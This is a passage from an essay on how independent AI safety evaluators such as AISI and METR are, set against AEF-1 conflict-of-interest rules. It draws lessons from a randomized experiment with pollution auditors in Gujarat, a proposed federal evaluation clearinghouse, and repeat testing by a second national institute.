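In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the academic researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that many of the forum's own members are too close to the companies. He traced the members' funding and their staff's careers, and described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move freely between all three. He asked whether the public would trust oil company inspectors who had similar ties.

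He considers an evaluator independent if a reasonable outsider would think it free from undue influence, which is close to the GAO's test for auditors. An evaluator can fail that test without proof that anyone slanted a result, and he offers no such proof in his post. He also wrote that he used AI extensively to make his chart of the connections and asked readers to report mistakes, so the individual links need checking. But the general pattern isn't in doubt, because the evaluators disclose some of it themselves.

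People involved in the forum replied privately to Bak-Coleman, pointing him to AEF-1. In December, he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that the standard was full of loopholes. The forum doesn't appear to have published a response to that post.

One of Bak-Coleman's complaints is that AEF-1 overlooks past and future jobs. He is right about the wording, as the checklist covers only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts interests from the previous four years. His examples are more mixed. In November 2026, METR assessed Anthropic with a team that included someone discussing a job there, and correctly answered "No" on simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so readers did find out. The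 checklist in an earlier METR report that covered OpenAI left out a contributor's recent job there. The general duty to disclose conflicts could have covered both cases, but it evidently isn't a reliable substitute for a specific question.

He also objects that the standard forbids control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. This again matches the standard's wording, although he acknowledges that evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding. His example is Goodfire, which became an assessor of OpenAI in November 2026, the year after Anthropic invested in it. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Some medical guideline panels let a member with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote. AISI could similarly let a scientist who does research with Anthropic advise on a test of Gemini but not decide the result.

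His most important criticism for AISI is that the prospect of future access can influence the findings of an evaluator who fears that the company won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. He argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this. He is right that disclosure doesn't remove the fear, but it can warn readers. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". In its letter, the forum goes further and asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. A company could sign this and still choose someone else next time, and it would be hard to show why.

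AISI's testers would have the same fear even if the institute followed AEF-1 perfectly. Reducing that fear would require changing what testers gain or lose by being honest.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that this can work comes from a two-year experiment at factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

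Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to send the regulator an audit every year. An auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and wrote a report. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Under strict rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests some auditors made up their readings.

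All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, puts the number in the new system at 233. Duflo and colleagues chose these plants at random and left the rest under the old rules. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
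- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

Near the end of the second year, the agency also made surprise checks at some plants still audited under the old rules, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary auditors were. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it wasn't. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look believable.

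Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. They also reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than those reported for the other plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems. So the new rules changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors got the work.

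About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied.) The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and their operators now expected it to find out.

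The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each one achieved. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

The experiment also bears on the theory that auditors can be unconsciously biased. Duflo and colleagues saw their reform as a test of whether better incentives could overcome auditors' close ties to their clients, and in Gujarat the incentives did. But an auditor who makes up a reading knows he is lying and can stop when lying no longer benefits him. An AI tester with an unconscious bias might respond much less to better incentives.

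### What an AI tester could copy

| Change in Gujarat | Possible version at AISI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Draw lots among qualified staff to lead each test | Few specialists, and the developer can refuse the test |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Already in place, since taxpayers pay the testers | The most valuable reward is access, which the developer controls |
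| Random, unannounced repeat checks | A second team repeats or rescores a random fifth of the tests | The team needs the same version of the model |
| Pay linked to accuracy | Promotion partly for results that others can reproduce | Nobody knows a model's true abilities |

The repeat checks look the most useful. If a random fifth of AISI's tests were repeated, a tester who went easy on a partner in five tests would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of having none of them checked. The checkers would have to choose the tests after the first team had finished, or the team might take extra care with those tests alone.

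Rewarding accuracy would be riskier, because a second tester with more time may find abilities the first one missed, so disagreement doesn't prove that the first was careless. AISI also shouldn't reward testers just for finding more danger, as this would replace one bias with another.

The largest difference is that Gujarat's plants couldn't refuse to be audited. If a plant didn't submit an audit, the authorities could close it and cut off its water and electricity. AISI can choose who tests Gemini, but Google DeepMind can decline to provide the model.

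A US proposal would apply some of Gujarat's changes to private AI auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so a developer could no longer replace a tough auditor with a more lenient one.

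Accreditation alone would not achieve this. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified them, but banks paid for the ratings and could switch to a more lenient agency if one was too strict. Having a neutral body assign the auditors is a good solution. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes only the central pool of money, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could set it up. If the industry also chose who received the money, much of the benefit would be lost.

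The clearinghouse would help a government tester most when the tester had a stake in the product. If CAISI had helped Microsoft design a safeguard, for example, the clearinghouse could choose another evaluator to test it. But membership would be optional, so a developer that expected bad results could stay out. The clearinghouse would also belong to the same federal government that told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Garcia and Siegel Singh recognise that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and they think this would affect private auditors under government oversight less than an agency that did the tests itself.

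### A second institute

AISI could also ask another government's institute to repeat its tests of a partner's models. The international network of these institutes, now called NAAIMES, includes Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States (NAAIMES, 2026). The repeat would be most useful if it came from an institute that does no research with the developer. This rules out the US institute, CAISI, for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the other companies it has agreements with.

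The network's members have tested models together three times, but sharing the work on one test is different from repeating it. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute designed new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. If Singapore and Britain had chosen a poor way to draw out the agents' abilities, Kenya's contribution would not have revealed the problem.

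A second institute should also test the model, preferably twice, first with AISI's exact settings to check that it gets the same numbers, and then with its own prompts and tools to see whether AISI missed anything. If it skipped the first step and got different results, nobody could tell whether AISI had been lenient or the different prompts and tools had changed the score. The service testers use to access a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found that one open model scored around 80% on a science test through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder.

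The second institute would still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1 abroad, neither AISI nor a Canadian or Japanese institute could have checked it. Once a model is public, anyone can test it without asking, but only with an ordinary user's access.

The two institutes might also soften their findings for the same reason. Suppose each has a 20% chance of softening a bad finding about a company. If their reasons are unrelated, both will soften it only 4% of the time. But if both do it because they want early access to the company's next model, the figure could be close to 20%, and the second test would add very little protection. It would help if one of the testers didn't need early access, such as a university group that tested only public models.

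Private evaluators could do the repeat tests instead, but they have ties of their own. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk. Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

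A checker with some ties can still be useful if those ties differ from AISI's. METR may want to please its donors or keep its own access to models, but it doesn't answer to a minister who hopes Google will invest, and it has no joint paper with AISI's partners to protect unless it chooses to write one. If METR and AISI tested the same Gemini model separately and both found its safeguards strong, that would be better evidence than two favourable reports from AISI.
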